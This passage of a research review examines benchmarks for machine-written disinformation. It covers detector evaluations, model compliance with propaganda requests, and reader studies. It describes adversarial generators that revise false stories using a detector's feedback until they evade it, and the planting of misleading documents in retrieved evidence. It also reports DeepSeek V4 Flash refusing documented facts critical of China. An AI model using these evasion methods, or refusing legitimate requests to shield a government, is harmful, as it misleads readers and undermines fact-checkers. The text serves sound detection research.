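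*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Satapara, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of error in summaries of articles from CNN-News18, an Indian news outlet. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 correct summaries. GPT-4 wrote about 1,000 false ones, each with an invented story, a statement or action credited to the wrong person, wrong numbers, or a slant for or against somebody. The researchers then trained several classifiers to label each summary as correct or name its error. BERT performed best, and its F1 scores were higher when it also saw a matching news article.

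| Kind of error | Summary only | Summary and article |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Invented story | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Wrong attribution | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Wrong numbers | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Wrong numbers were hard to spot in the summary alone, presumably because they read just like right ones. Adding the article hardly helped, which suggests that BERT had not learned to compare the two texts. The higher scores are less reliable than they look because GPT-3.5 wrote every correct summary and GPT-4 every false one, so a classifier could partly separate them by telling the two models apart. The researchers had chosen GPT-3.5 for the correct summaries because it wrote them as well as GPT-4 at about a fifteenth of the cost. The slanted summaries also came from a short list of contentious topics, including Narendra Modi and the war in Ukraine, so the topic alone may have helped BERT identify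 them.

In an earlier paper also called *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Lucas, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 both to paraphrase true news and to falsify it to a minor, major or critical degree. Because the same model wrote the true and false text in their framework, F3, machine style was no longer a sign of falsehood. But some of the "false" versions were still true, and some of the paraphrases contained new errors.

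To remove these, the researchers compared every text with its source. Three language models voted on whether the two were logically consistent in the way the label required, which eliminated 3,617 of the 43,272 texts. Another program then scored factual agreement from 0 to 1. The researchers kept false texts that scored at most 0.36 and true ones that scored at least 0.61, which eliminated 3,281 supposedly false texts and 8,707 supposedly true ones. Together, the checks removed 36% of the texts and left 27,667. Judged by the factual agreement scores, GPT-3.5 introduced errors into paraphrases more often than it failed to falsify articles.

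This kind of check may also discard the most realistic falsehoods. A careful liar might want a long article with only one number changed, but such an article agrees with its source almost everywhere, so it might score above 0.36 and drop out of the dataset.

Lucas and colleagues concluded that language models had more trouble detecting human-written disinformation than machine-written disinformation, the reverse of Chen and Shu's finding. GPT-3.5's macro-F1 on articles was 0.66 for human-written material and between 0.82 and 0.85 for machine-written material. However, those articles, or the originals they were based on, dated from before September 2021, when the model's training data ended. On later articles, it scored 0.72 for human-written material and between 0.68 and 0.71 for machine-written material, and on later social media posts the human-written material was clearly easier. The two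 studies also measured different things, because Lucas and colleagues' scores count mistakes on true items and their machine-written falsehoods began as true news rather than as hoaxes.

### Errors that nobody asked for

Unintended error is the only one of the five methods without an attacker, so a test built on it measures only the risk from honest use. Researchers cannot choose where the errors occur, and the errors change with each new model, so these tests go out of date quickly. Chen and Shu had ChatGPT write 100 news items without asking for anything false. They counted these as misinformation because the model, which lacked current information, tended to make up names, dates and quotations. Human readers caught 9.6% of them and GPT-4 caught 10%. Both shares were lower than for any kind of deliberate falsehood that people judged in the study.

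In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues compared how unintended and deliberate falsehoods affect question-answering systems. These systems search a large collection of texts for relevant passages, and a language model uses those passages to work out an answer. The researchers tested them on 1,500 general questions, with Wikipedia as the collection, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19, with news articles.

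For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote a document to add to the collection. In one version, it tried to answer the question and sometimes made unintended errors. In the others, it wrote a document supporting a false answer chosen beforehand, edited a real passage to support that answer, or restated the answer ten times. The additions made up about 0.1% of the news collection and even less of the Wikipedia one.

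Deliberate falsehoods reduced the number of correct answers by between 14% and 87%, depending on the system and the type of document. The 87% is a relative loss, from 28.2% of the general questions answered correctly to 3.5%. Repetition did the most damage, although a person would probably find such a document strange and might not be convinced by it.

The unintended errors could also seriously reduce accuracy. One system answered 32.6% of the COVID-19 questions correctly with the original news collection, 24.7% when the researchers added the deliberately edited passages, and 19.8% when they added passages GPT-3.5 had written when not asked to deceive. However, the researchers had created a document for every question in the test, whereas a real attacker would have to guess the questions, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of ordinary harm.

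Pan and colleagues also trained what they called a misinformation detector, though its task was to separate machine-written passages from human-written ones. Its AUC was at least 0.91 when they trained it on the same kind of documents as in the test. When they trained it instead on machine-written text in the style of Wikipedia, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.65.

### What people did with chatbots

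In all these studies, researchers decided how a malicious user would work. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a competition in which people could write false news however they liked. Pennsylvania State University held it for its students and staff over four weeks in spring 2024. The 110 participants used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, to produce 252 stories. They had to describe how they made each story and explain why it was false. A panel of experts awarded prizes of $500, $300 and $200 for the most persuasive and consequential stories.

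A second group, made up of 84 people who were nearly all students, then judged the stories. Each person read nine fake stories and nine real ones without using the internet, and the four most accurate won $50 each. Three different people judged each fake story. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

Both people and GPT-4o caught about 60% of the fake stories, when guessing would have caught half. But GPT-4o correctly identified 68% more of the real stories than people did. The people knew they would see fakes and tended to be too suspicious. GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage, since the real stories came from major news outlets and some may have been in its training data. Its knowledge was less useful for stories about the university and its surroundings. It caught 29% of these and people caught 67%, though there were only about two dozen of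 them.

The test also contained an obvious shortcut, because all the real stories came with pictures but only 63 of the 252 fake ones did. A reader who labelled every story without a picture as fake would have caught 75% of the fakes and made no mistakes on the real ones. The actual score of 60% suggests that few people noticed. The test included no true stories written by a machine either, so a reader who could recognise a chatbot's prose would have scored well without judging any claims. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) criticises most studies of human readers for the same flaw.

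Participants reported giving the chatbot a false statement to expand for 46% of the stories, a simple instruction for 27%, an existing article to imitate for 17%, and true facts to distort for 12%. Many also asked for changes of style or repeated revisions, and they edited 9% of the stories by hand. Expansion is therefore a reasonable model of what untrained users do. Altering a true article is convenient for researchers because it gives them a clear label, but fewer participants worked that way.

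Human effort seemed to make the stories harder to detect. GPT-4o identified 60% of the competition entries as fake, compared with 77% of 300 items from LLMFake that ChatGPT had written with little guidance. Google's Gemini identified 69% of the competition entries and 80% of the LLMFake items. But the two sets also differed in age, subject and generator, so human effort may explain only part of the gap.

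Students competing for a prize resemble propagandists in some ways. They had a reason to deceive, could choose their own methods and used the same chatbots available to anyone, so the competition was more realistic than repeating a single instruction thousands of times. But they wrote only two or three stories each, whereas an influence operation may need a steady supply. They had no particular audience to win over and could not watch a story spread and adjust the next one. The rules required demonstrably false stories, while a propagandist may prefer a claim that nobody can check. Their choice of subjects was also unusual, with 20% of the stories about scientific research and 13% about US politics. The competition is good evidence of what an ordinary person can do with a chatbot in an afternoon or two, but weaker evidence about organised campaigns.

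### The falsehoods that models declined to write

Models refuse some requests for false news, so the dataset lacks those articles. Suppose researchers request 500 false articles about vaccines and 500 about local councils, and the model refuses 200 of the vaccine requests. Vaccine articles then make up 37.5% of the dataset (300 of 800) instead of half. These 300 articles are probably also milder than the 200 refused ones would have been, so the benchmark may underrepresent the most harmful claims.

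In 2023, ChatGPT refused 95 of Chen and Shu's 100 open requests for misinformation but none of their requests to paraphrase, rewrite or expand an existing text. At that rate, the 100 freely invented items in LLMFake would have taken about 2,000 attempts. Those items got past the model's safeguards, and they may differ from the falsehoods it usually refused to write.

A model asked to support a false claim sometimes debunks it instead. In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*, Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) had models write tweets that agreed or disagreed with false claims, as extra training data. Refusals ranged from 3.8% for GPT-4o to 18.7% for the older GPT-3.5, and a program filtered them out. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet supporting the claim that boiled garlic cures COVID-19, one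 of the four debunked it. Such a tweet is harder to recognise than a refusal, so it can enter the dataset with the wrong label.

Tweets generated by GPT-4o raised the macro-F1 of Choi and colleagues' classifier from 0.773 to 0.793, hardly more than translating real tweets into another language and back did. Tweets generated by GPT-3.5 lowered it to 0.692. The researchers partly attribute this difference to the models' safeguards, which is plausible, but the models also differed in general ability.

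The gaps depend on the language as well as the model. Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, had 16 open models write 17,280 short texts for or against false narratives in ten languages. Safety messages appeared in 19% of the English texts but 5% of the Hungarian ones. They appeared in 32% of the texts from one version of Meta's Llama and 1% of those from a later version of the same size. Some models added disclaimers instead, including one that did so in 47% of its texts. A detector can use these disclaimers as a shortcut if researchers leave them in, but deleting the affected texts removes a large part of that model's output.

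Researchers can reduce the gaps by using several generators. This is also realistic, since a malicious user whose request fails can try another model.

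## A 2026 benchmark step by step, and generators that receive feedback

MANYFAKE, a benchmark Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, contains 6,798 false articles made by six methods. Each method covers the same topics, so the scores can show which kinds of falsehood detectors miss most often. The best detector caught about 95% of the articles that expanded a false claim, but only 61% to 66% of those that slightly altered a true one. These percentages are easy to misread because the benchmark contains no true articles and its labels depend mostly on what the researchers asked the generator to do.

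### From 4,000 claims to 6,798 articles

The researchers started with 4,000 claims that Snopes had already checked, half of them true and half false. They left out claims with unclear verdicts, such as "mixture" or "unproven". They took their six methods from what people did in the Penn State competition. Three are invention from a topic, expansion of a false claim and imitation of a published article's style. The other three are ways of distorting true facts:

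- Small change: the model reports a true claim with a few details altered.
- Mismatch: it combines a true claim with background from a different story.
- Invented context: it surrounds a true claim with made-up details, such as organisations or events.

In the Larkfield example, a story with a mismatch might report the vote correctly but add another town's budget crisis, and a story with an invented context might add a made-up petition.

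GPT-5 mini wrote the articles for five of the methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the imitations because GPT-5 mini could not open web pages. Any difference between the imitations and the other articles may therefore be due to the model instead of the method. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, then revised every article in one of four ways, chosen at random: adding invented authorities, adding background, adjusting the style or adding true statements. It revised about half of the articles up to three times in a row. For the other half, it wrote three versions and selected the one it rated most convincing.

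Finally, a rule-based program stood in for a human editor and removed leftover notes and disclaimers. The benchmark therefore imitates people working with a model, but no person edited the articles.

An article built on a false claim can still contain a good deal of truth. One finished article reports that the Three Stooges performed at half-time of the first Super Bowl, in 1967. It cites an invented national archive of live entertainment, but it gives the right date and names two university marching bands that did play.

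The researchers trimmed the collection until each method had the same number of articles on each of eight topics, which left 1,133 articles per method.

### What the detectors caught

Wang and colleagues gave nine language models only the title and text of each article and asked whether it was real or fake. The table gives the share of articles that each of three models called fake. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were set to reason at medium length before answering. Where there are two figures, they are for the two ways of revising the articles.

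| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 29% | 88–89% | 95% |
| Invention | 10–12% | 64–67% | 90–92% |
| Imitation | 12–13% | 60–64% | 75–77% |
| Invented context | 1–2% | 46–56% | 70–78% |
| Mismatch | 2% | 43–47% | 63–66% |
| Small change | 1–2% | 46–52% | 61–66% |

GPT-4o flagged only 17 of the 1,133 articles with small changes. The newer models did far better, but they too missed many more of the articles based on true claims. This is partly because the models could not look anything up, so a fact-checking system with access to sources might do much better on the same articles.

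Wang and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that longer reasoning helped mainly with obvious fabrications. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's detection rate rose by 11 or 12 percentage points on articles with small changes, but by only 3 points on expansions, where it had little room to improve. GPT-5.1 gained little from more reasoning, and its score on invented articles fell by 6 points.

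Companies have since released newer models, including Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but nobody appears to have published their scores on MANYFAKE. Their scores would probably be higher, though not necessarily because they are better at judging truth. Every article in the collection is machine-written, and newer models are much better at recognising machine-written text. In one test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), GPT-4o correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written the prose in 55% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 94%. A model that tended to classify machine-written text as fake, as the detectors of Su and colleagues did, could score very well on MANYFAKE without checking any facts.

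### A test without true articles

MANYFAKE, like LLMFake, contains no true articles, so the scores that Wang and colleagues call accuracy measure only recall. A detector that called everything fake would score 100%, and one that flagged 63% of all articles at random would roughly match Gemini 3 Flash on small changes. Wang and colleagues report no false positive rate that could rule out indiscriminate flagging as an explanation for the scores.

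Comparisons between the six methods are more reliable than comparisons between detectors, because a detector that tends to call articles fake should do so for all six. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 outscored GPT-4o in 11 of 12 comparisons on MANYFAKE. But on *LiveFact*, whose 4,392 claims are split almost evenly between real, fake and ambiguous, it averaged 50% and GPT-4o averaged 67%. The most likely explanation is that Llama called more articles fake, whether or not they were.

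Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, measured how often models wrongly call real articles fake, which MANYFAKE leaves out. Lai asked four models to judge 1,800 real articles from GossipCop, of which 1,421 were celebrity stories and 379 were hard news, such as reports on crime. The table shows how many articles each model wrongly called fake.

| Model | Celebrity stories | Hard news |
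|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

These results suggest that Gemini 3 Flash did not achieve its high recall on MANYFAKE by labelling everything fake. The evidence is indirect, because Lai used different instructions and older articles, some of which may have been in the models' training data. Lai also tested GPT-5.2, a later model than the GPT-5.1 that Wang and colleagues tested, but its results show that high recall can conceal many false positives. Single runs can also be unreliable. When Lai asked DeepSeek-V3.2 again about the 249 celebrity stories it had wrongly flagged as fake, it called 94 of them real.

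Lai's real articles were written by people, so MANYFAKE would need a control group of true, machine-written articles to test whether a detector would also reject those. *BLUFF*, a multilingual benchmark, includes model-edited real news as well as model-falsified news.

### When the process supplies the label

An article in MANYFAKE counts as fake because the researchers asked a model to falsify it. To find out how often the model had done so, two researchers independently reviewed 480 articles, 80 for each method, looking up facts when needed, and flagged 49.

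| Problem | Articles |
|---|---|
| The model refused | 7 |
| The article admitted to being fictional | 7 |
| The article corrected the false claim | 17 |
| The reviewers could not establish whether it was true or false | 18 |

The reviewers agreed on 93.5% of the articles, but two people who each flagged a tenth of them at random would still agree on about 82%.

The 17 corrections are the most troublesome. If such an article stays in the collection with the label "fake", a detector that correctly accepts it loses a point. Wang and colleagues therefore searched the whole collection for the first three problems, using keywords and then a language model, and removed the articles they found. They put the share of good articles in the sample at 96% after this clean-up, which matches counting only the 18 unsettled articles out of 449 as bad. If the same share holds for the whole collection, about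 270 of its labels are uncertain.

If the 18 unsettled articles were spread evenly over the six methods, there would be too few doubtful labels to explain a 30-point gap between expansions and small changes. But Wang and colleagues do not break the flagged articles down by method, and small changes may well be the hardest to verify. If all 18 were small changes, more than a fifth of the 80 reviewed labels for that method would be in doubt, and labeling errors could account for much of the gap.

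The review also took place before Qwen3-4B revised the articles. In about a quarter of cases, the revision consisted of adding true statements, and any revision could have weakened or removed the original falsehood. The automatic checks on the finished articles covered length, sentence length, readability and repetition, but not whether the articles were still false.

Some articles do not fit a label of real or fake. Every sentence in a mismatched article may be true, and the article may mislead only by suggesting a connection between them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their articles contain only partial or subtle distortions and that they did not check every claim.

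*LiveFact* allows a third answer, "ambiguous", for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. A model judges each claim three times, first using only evidence from at least three days before the event, then evidence up to the day of the event, and finally evidence up to three days after it. Human reviewers decide which answer the evidence justifies each time. With the earliest evidence, the right answer is "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims.

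The third label makes the test one-sided again, because "ambiguous" is the correct answer in 84% of these early cases. A program that always gave that answer would be right more often than GPT-5.2, which managed 81%. On macro-F1, which gives each of the three answers equal weight, GPT-5.2 scored 64%, while the constant answer would score about 30%.

### The case for controlled generation

Wang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that nobody records how people write real false news. A researcher who collects such articles can seldom tell which began as true reports and which were invented, and so cannot compare the two. In MANYFAKE, the method is known and the topics are balanced. This is a good argument for using the collection to compare methods.

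Wang and colleagues also describe the benchmark's limits. It covers only six methods and eight topics, and real falsehoods often come with pictures or video. People with a political aim may work differently from competition participants, although Wang and colleagues expect the basic methods to be similar. Some campaigns are meant mainly to damage trust, so their harm depends on the audience and cannot be judged from a single article.

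Wang and colleagues' claim that mixed-truth articles are closer to real misinformation has less support. Half of MANYFAKE consists of distorted true claims, but only 12% of the competition's stories started from true facts. Gemini 3 Flash caught about 77% of MANYFAKE, or about 87% if its scores are weighted by how often competition participants reported using each method. Wang and colleagues also conclude that mixed-truth stories are more convincing to readers, but they did not test the stories on readers.

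### A generator that learns why it failed

The articles in MANYFAKE stay the same however well detectors do on them. A real opponent who notices that a platform has removed a post can try again. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of false articles, and that someone can test different versions in private before publishing one. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* versions does so is

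1 − 0.9ⁿ,

or 65% for ten versions and 88% for twenty. Versions of the same story often fail for the same reason, so the true chances would be lower. Still, a recall of 90% on a fixed test set is no guarantee of 90% against an opponent who can retry. Monthly updates like those of *LiveFact* keep the news fresh, but the new claims are not a response to any detector either.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, built a test in which the generator receives feedback from the detector. They took 431 NBC News stories from March 2024, after their models' training data ended, and had GPT-4o introduce errors. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as the detector, retrieved related reports from an archive of 811,000 news articles, rated how plausible each story was and gave its reasons. The generator then used those reasons to revise the story, and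 the process continued for six rounds.

The table shows how well several detectors separated the true stories from the false ones before and after the revisions. The figures are AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Sources it could use | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.585 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4o | News archive | 0.824 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 | News archive | 0.813 | 0.674 |
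| Gemini Pro | News archive | 0.749 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4o | Google | 0.931 | 0.861 |

Scores fell most for GPT-4o with the news archive, the detector that had supplied the feedback. Without sources, GPT-4o had scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on the older collections of Su and colleagues and of Chen and Shu, but it was already close to guessing on the first version. Most of its difficulty therefore came from how recent the news was, not from the feedback.

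The labels in this test are more reliable than those in MANYFAKE, because every false story had to contradict a particular true one. A program checked for the contradiction, and the researchers then read all the final pairs and removed 29 that lacked it. That left 402 true and 402 false stories. About 7% of rewrites lacked the contradiction in both the first round and the last, so the detectors' decline was not due to a growing number of accidentally true stories. The false stories were still easy for people with access to Google to check, and human checkers correctly labelled 99% of a sample of 100 stories from the last round.

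The reasons helped the generator more when the detector had based them on retrieved reports. After six rounds, the AUC fell to 0.649 with these reasons, compared with 0.714 with reasons from a detector without sources. Chen and colleagues also tried withholding the reasons and using only the detector's scores to choose among the generator's rewrites. This still lowered the AUC over the two rounds they tested, but by less.

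One story was about a parliamentary election in Iran. An early rewrite moved it to Saudi Arabia, and the detector flagged that Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the fifth round, the story again placed the election in Iran, but gave the wrong day and a false cause for earlier protests. The detector rated this version 9.17 out of 10 for plausibility, close to the average of 9.3 for true stories.

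This example also shows a weakness of the test. The generator could drop one falsehood and try another, and some of its successes were trivial, such as a misspelt name. A propagandist usually has a particular claim to spread and cannot replace it with a wrong date that a detector would miss. The test measures how well a generator finds errors that a detector overlooks, and many of these would not help a propagandist.

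### How much feedback would an opponent get?

Chen and colleagues consider their setup realistic because fact-checkers publish the reasons for their verdicts. But a fact-checker usually explains a verdict once, after the claim has spread, and does not comment on six successive drafts. A platform that removes a post may give no useful reason, and it can suspend an account that repeatedly tests what it will allow. An opponent may also have to practise on one detector and face another. With the same news archive, the AUC of detectors that had given no feedback fell by 0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.175 for the one that had. When GPT-4o used Google instead of the archive, the drop was only 0.07. Unlimited feedback from the detector being tested is therefore closer to a worst case than to what can be expected in practice.

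Detectors can adapt too. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset to train a small detector over five rounds. In each round, the generator received the detector's feedback on its earlier articles and wrote new ones, which the detector then trained on. With access to retrieved reports, detectors trained this way reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.76, depending on the generator. Detectors trained for five rounds against a fixed generator reached 0.68 to 0.71.

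The adaptive detectors kept their advantage on false articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, which had played no part in the training. They scored about 0.69, and the others scored between 0.63 and 0.67. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Their generator also received information from inside the detector that an outsider would not normally have, including which words had most influenced its decision. The generator is therefore a poor model of a real opponent, but this does no harm in training, where the purpose is to expose as many weaknesses as possible. The resulting detector is still far from reliable. With an AUC of 0.75, it would rank a false article as more believable than a true one about a quarter of the time.

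### Changed pictures and planted evidence

An opponent can also interfere with the material that a detector relies on. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Drifting Away from Truth*, tested this with DriftBench, a collection of 16,000 news items, each pairing a picture with a short text. They started with 2,000 real items and 2,000 false ones that paired a genuine photograph with another story's text. Generative models then reworded texts, produced variants of pictures, and invented some false stories. On the varied items, the F1 scores of six detectors fell by an average of 14.8%. All six could process pictures, and most used retrieved evidence.

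Most of the loss came from the new pictures, and the new wording made little difference. With the new pictures, GPT-4o mini's recall on false items rose from 91.1% to 93.1%, but the share of real items that it correctly accepted fell from 75.6% to 35.7%. A collection of only false items would not have shown this drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed in the same direction.

Some of these rejections are open to dispute. Li and colleagues still labeled an item real after replacing its photograph with a machine-generated variant, as long as the meaning stayed the same. Three graduate students judged that it did in nearly all of the items they reviewed. But in one story, about a 27-year-old returning to Afghanistan, the original photograph showed a person in military clothing and the variant showed a soldier in a helicopter. GPT-4o mini classified the story with the variant as misinformation.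 Many editors would also object to presenting a synthetic picture as a news photograph, even if the text were accurate.

Li and colleagues also added misleading documents to the evidence that accompanied the items with new pictures. All six detectors lost accuracy, by 3 to 27 percentage points. GPT-4o mini fell from 64.4% to 44.6%, which is worse than guessing when half of the items are real. SNIFFER and LEMMA are both specialised systems built to check news against retrieved evidence, but SNIFFER lost the least accuracy of the six and LEMMA lost the most. The researchers put the documents directly into the evidence, so the test shows how much damage such documents could do once a search had found them. A real opponent would first have to get them into the search results, and DriftBench does not measure how hard that is.

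## Simulated misuse that tests models, readers and fact-checkers

A model can be used to mislead people only if it complies with a request to write a falsehood and readers find the result convincing. Even if nobody believes it, a fact-checker may still spend time on it. Researchers have simulated each of these steps without testing a detector. Such studies can measure what models will write and how people respond to it on a survey page, but the effects of publishing it are much harder to measure.

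### Early tests with GPT-3

In 2021, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presented one of the first broad tests of simulated misuse. CSET tried GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 was best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It also did fairly well at writing a story to fit a headline and at rewriting news from another viewpoint. It could imitate the posts behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, though CSET did not know how believers would have responded to the imitations. In messages aimed at particular groups, it used stereotypes and racist language.

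The remaining task was to change people's minds. The researchers selected five short messages written by GPT-3 about sanctions on China and showed them to survey respondents. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled. Because the researchers had selected the messages, the result reflects the work of people and a model together.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent first rated the main claims of four of the original articles without reading about them, then read an original or GPT-3 article on each of the other two topics and rated its main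 claim. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a person improved its instructions | 46.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
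| Improved instructions, and only the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

Workers had already rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, but agreement with a claim is closer to what a propagandist wants. GPT-3 came close to the real propaganda with very little human help. The 52.7% figure is less reliable, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best articles. Some of these probably scored highest by luck, and a propagandist would have to choose without knowing the scores. The real propaganda was also a weak comparison, since only 38.7% of respondents found it trustworthy. Most respondents had probably given little thought to Saudi funding for the wall, so a single article could easily change their answer.

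### Whether models comply

GPT-3 had little of the safety training that now leads some models to refuse such work. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) measured refusals by 13 models announced between 2019 and April 2024. They sent each model 2,200 plain requests for material that a disinformation campaign might use in a British election, including news articles, profiles for fake accounts, posts and replies. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test.

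This is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the requests were harmless on their own. A model has no reason to refuse to write a profile of a left-wing resident of some town, for example. The oldest models also often produced incoherent text, which would be useless to a campaign even though it isn't a refusal. All three models refused more often when asked to write from a right-wing perspective and when the false claim was about a female or Labour politician.

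*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) uses newer models and claims from real campaigns. The researchers collected potentially harmful claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting these claims, using four wordings of the request. Another model then judged the answers, counting an answer as compliance if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful, but not if it removed most of the harmful content. To check whether a model simply avoided politics, the researchers also requested posts about 50 harmless facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO. The table shows six of the models.

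| Model | Wrote a post about a state-linked claim | Complied, state-linked claims | Complied, harmless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 13% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 45% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 67% | 96% |
| Ministral 14B | 100% | 91% | 96% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Ministral 14B both almost always wrote a post, so a count of refusals alone would have rated them about the same. But GPT-5.6 Sol toned down or dropped the claim in more than half of its answers, while Ministral 14B added harmful details in 62% of its.

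A model can also have a low compliance rate for reasons other than good judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of the harmless requests, because it often added advice about journalistic ethics that the judge counted as weakening the post. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests. It complied with only 18% of requests for posts about well-documented facts critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and these refusals protected the Chinese government's reputation rather than readers.

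Compliance also doesn't always mean that a model has written something false. Quelle and colleagues left out claims that an automated fact-check found to be true, but kept those it could not verify. Some state propaganda makes predictions, such as that Ukraine cannot win the war, which nobody can yet call true or false. All the requests were in English, and the researchers expect compliance to be higher in other languages.

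How often a model refuses can also vary greatly with the falsehoods it is asked to support. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a post in only 20% of cases on *InfoOps Bench*. But when Yu and colleagues asked it to write posts supporting their 540 invented claims about what category something belongs to, it explicitly refused only 13. Claude Opus 5 refused three, and the other eight models refused none. Most of those claims were not political, so there was less reason to refuse.

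### What readers can tell

Loth, Kappes and Pahl built a website called JudgeGPT for *Can Humans Tell?*, where readers rate authorship and truth on separate sliders from 0 to 100. The authorship slider runs from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the truth slider runs from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate".

The researchers collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on texts written by humans and by six models, the most recent being GPT-4o. Readers gave machine-written and human-written texts similar scores on both scales. The average authorship score for every model was between 44 and 55, close to the middle of the scale. People became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they seemed to tire and increasingly chose "fake".

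The researchers conclude that people cannot reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the totals. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If readers saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgments were about human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 1,054 people each judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than the published total. Both scales mainly compare human and machine texts, so the comparison doesn't show how well readers separated true news from false news.

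Williams and colleagues used a more balanced design, in which each of 2,340 participants judged equal numbers of texts by people and by one of the 13 models. Texts from nine of the models passed as human more than half the time on average. Llama 3's texts passed 62% of the time, more often than the texts people had written. This supports the conclusion of *Can Humans Tell?* with a stronger comparison. However, the participants knew that the material was fictional, so the experiment could not measure whether they would have believed it.

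People do somewhat better with generated images, but they also mistake many real images for generated ones. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied images that imitate trustworthy documents, such as official notices, receipts and screenshots of news sites. One example is a fake notice postponing an exam. Twenty university students judged 100 generated and 100 real images, with five students judging each image.

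| | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Majority of five students | 63.0% | 27.0% |

The students did better than guessing, which would have produced equal percentages in the two columns, but about 37% of the images that individual students flagged were real. The generated images contained usable clues, since Hive AI, a commercial detector, caught 75.2% of the full collection of 600 while wrongly flagging 0.9% of 450 real images. The researchers had edited some of the real images to include more scans, cropped views and similar styles, which may have made them look suspicious.

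Yang and colleagues tested only whether people could recognise a generated image, not whether they could recognise a false claim. The students were also looking for fakes, whereas a person scrolling past an exam notice would probably be more interested in the new date than in whether the image was generated.

### The work left for fact-checkers

Fact-checkers have to choose what to investigate after a quick look. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly a machine-written article would compete for fact-checkers' attention and how much work it would appear to need. They asked seven models to invent articles and distort real ones on 60 topics, including measles, election integrity and inflation. Each request was made in seven ways, for a total of 7 × 7 × 60 × 2 = 5,880 attempts. The researchers describe these as 5,880 articles, although the number includes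 refusals.

A model, GPT-5.2, rated each usable article from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Rating of 1 | Rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Pure opinion | Full of specific claims that evidence could disprove |
| Harm | No plausible way to cause harm | Could cause severe, widespread or irreversible harm |
| Source credibility | Unknown outlet that cites no real institutions | Authoritative-looking outlet that cites many |
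| Imitation of journalism | Obvious failures of format | Looks exactly like real journalism |
| Cost of checking | Less than a minute's work | Several claims need an expert, and some may be impossible to verify |

The overall score, called VEX, also takes into account how often the models produced an article:

VEX = success rate × non-refusal rate × average rating.

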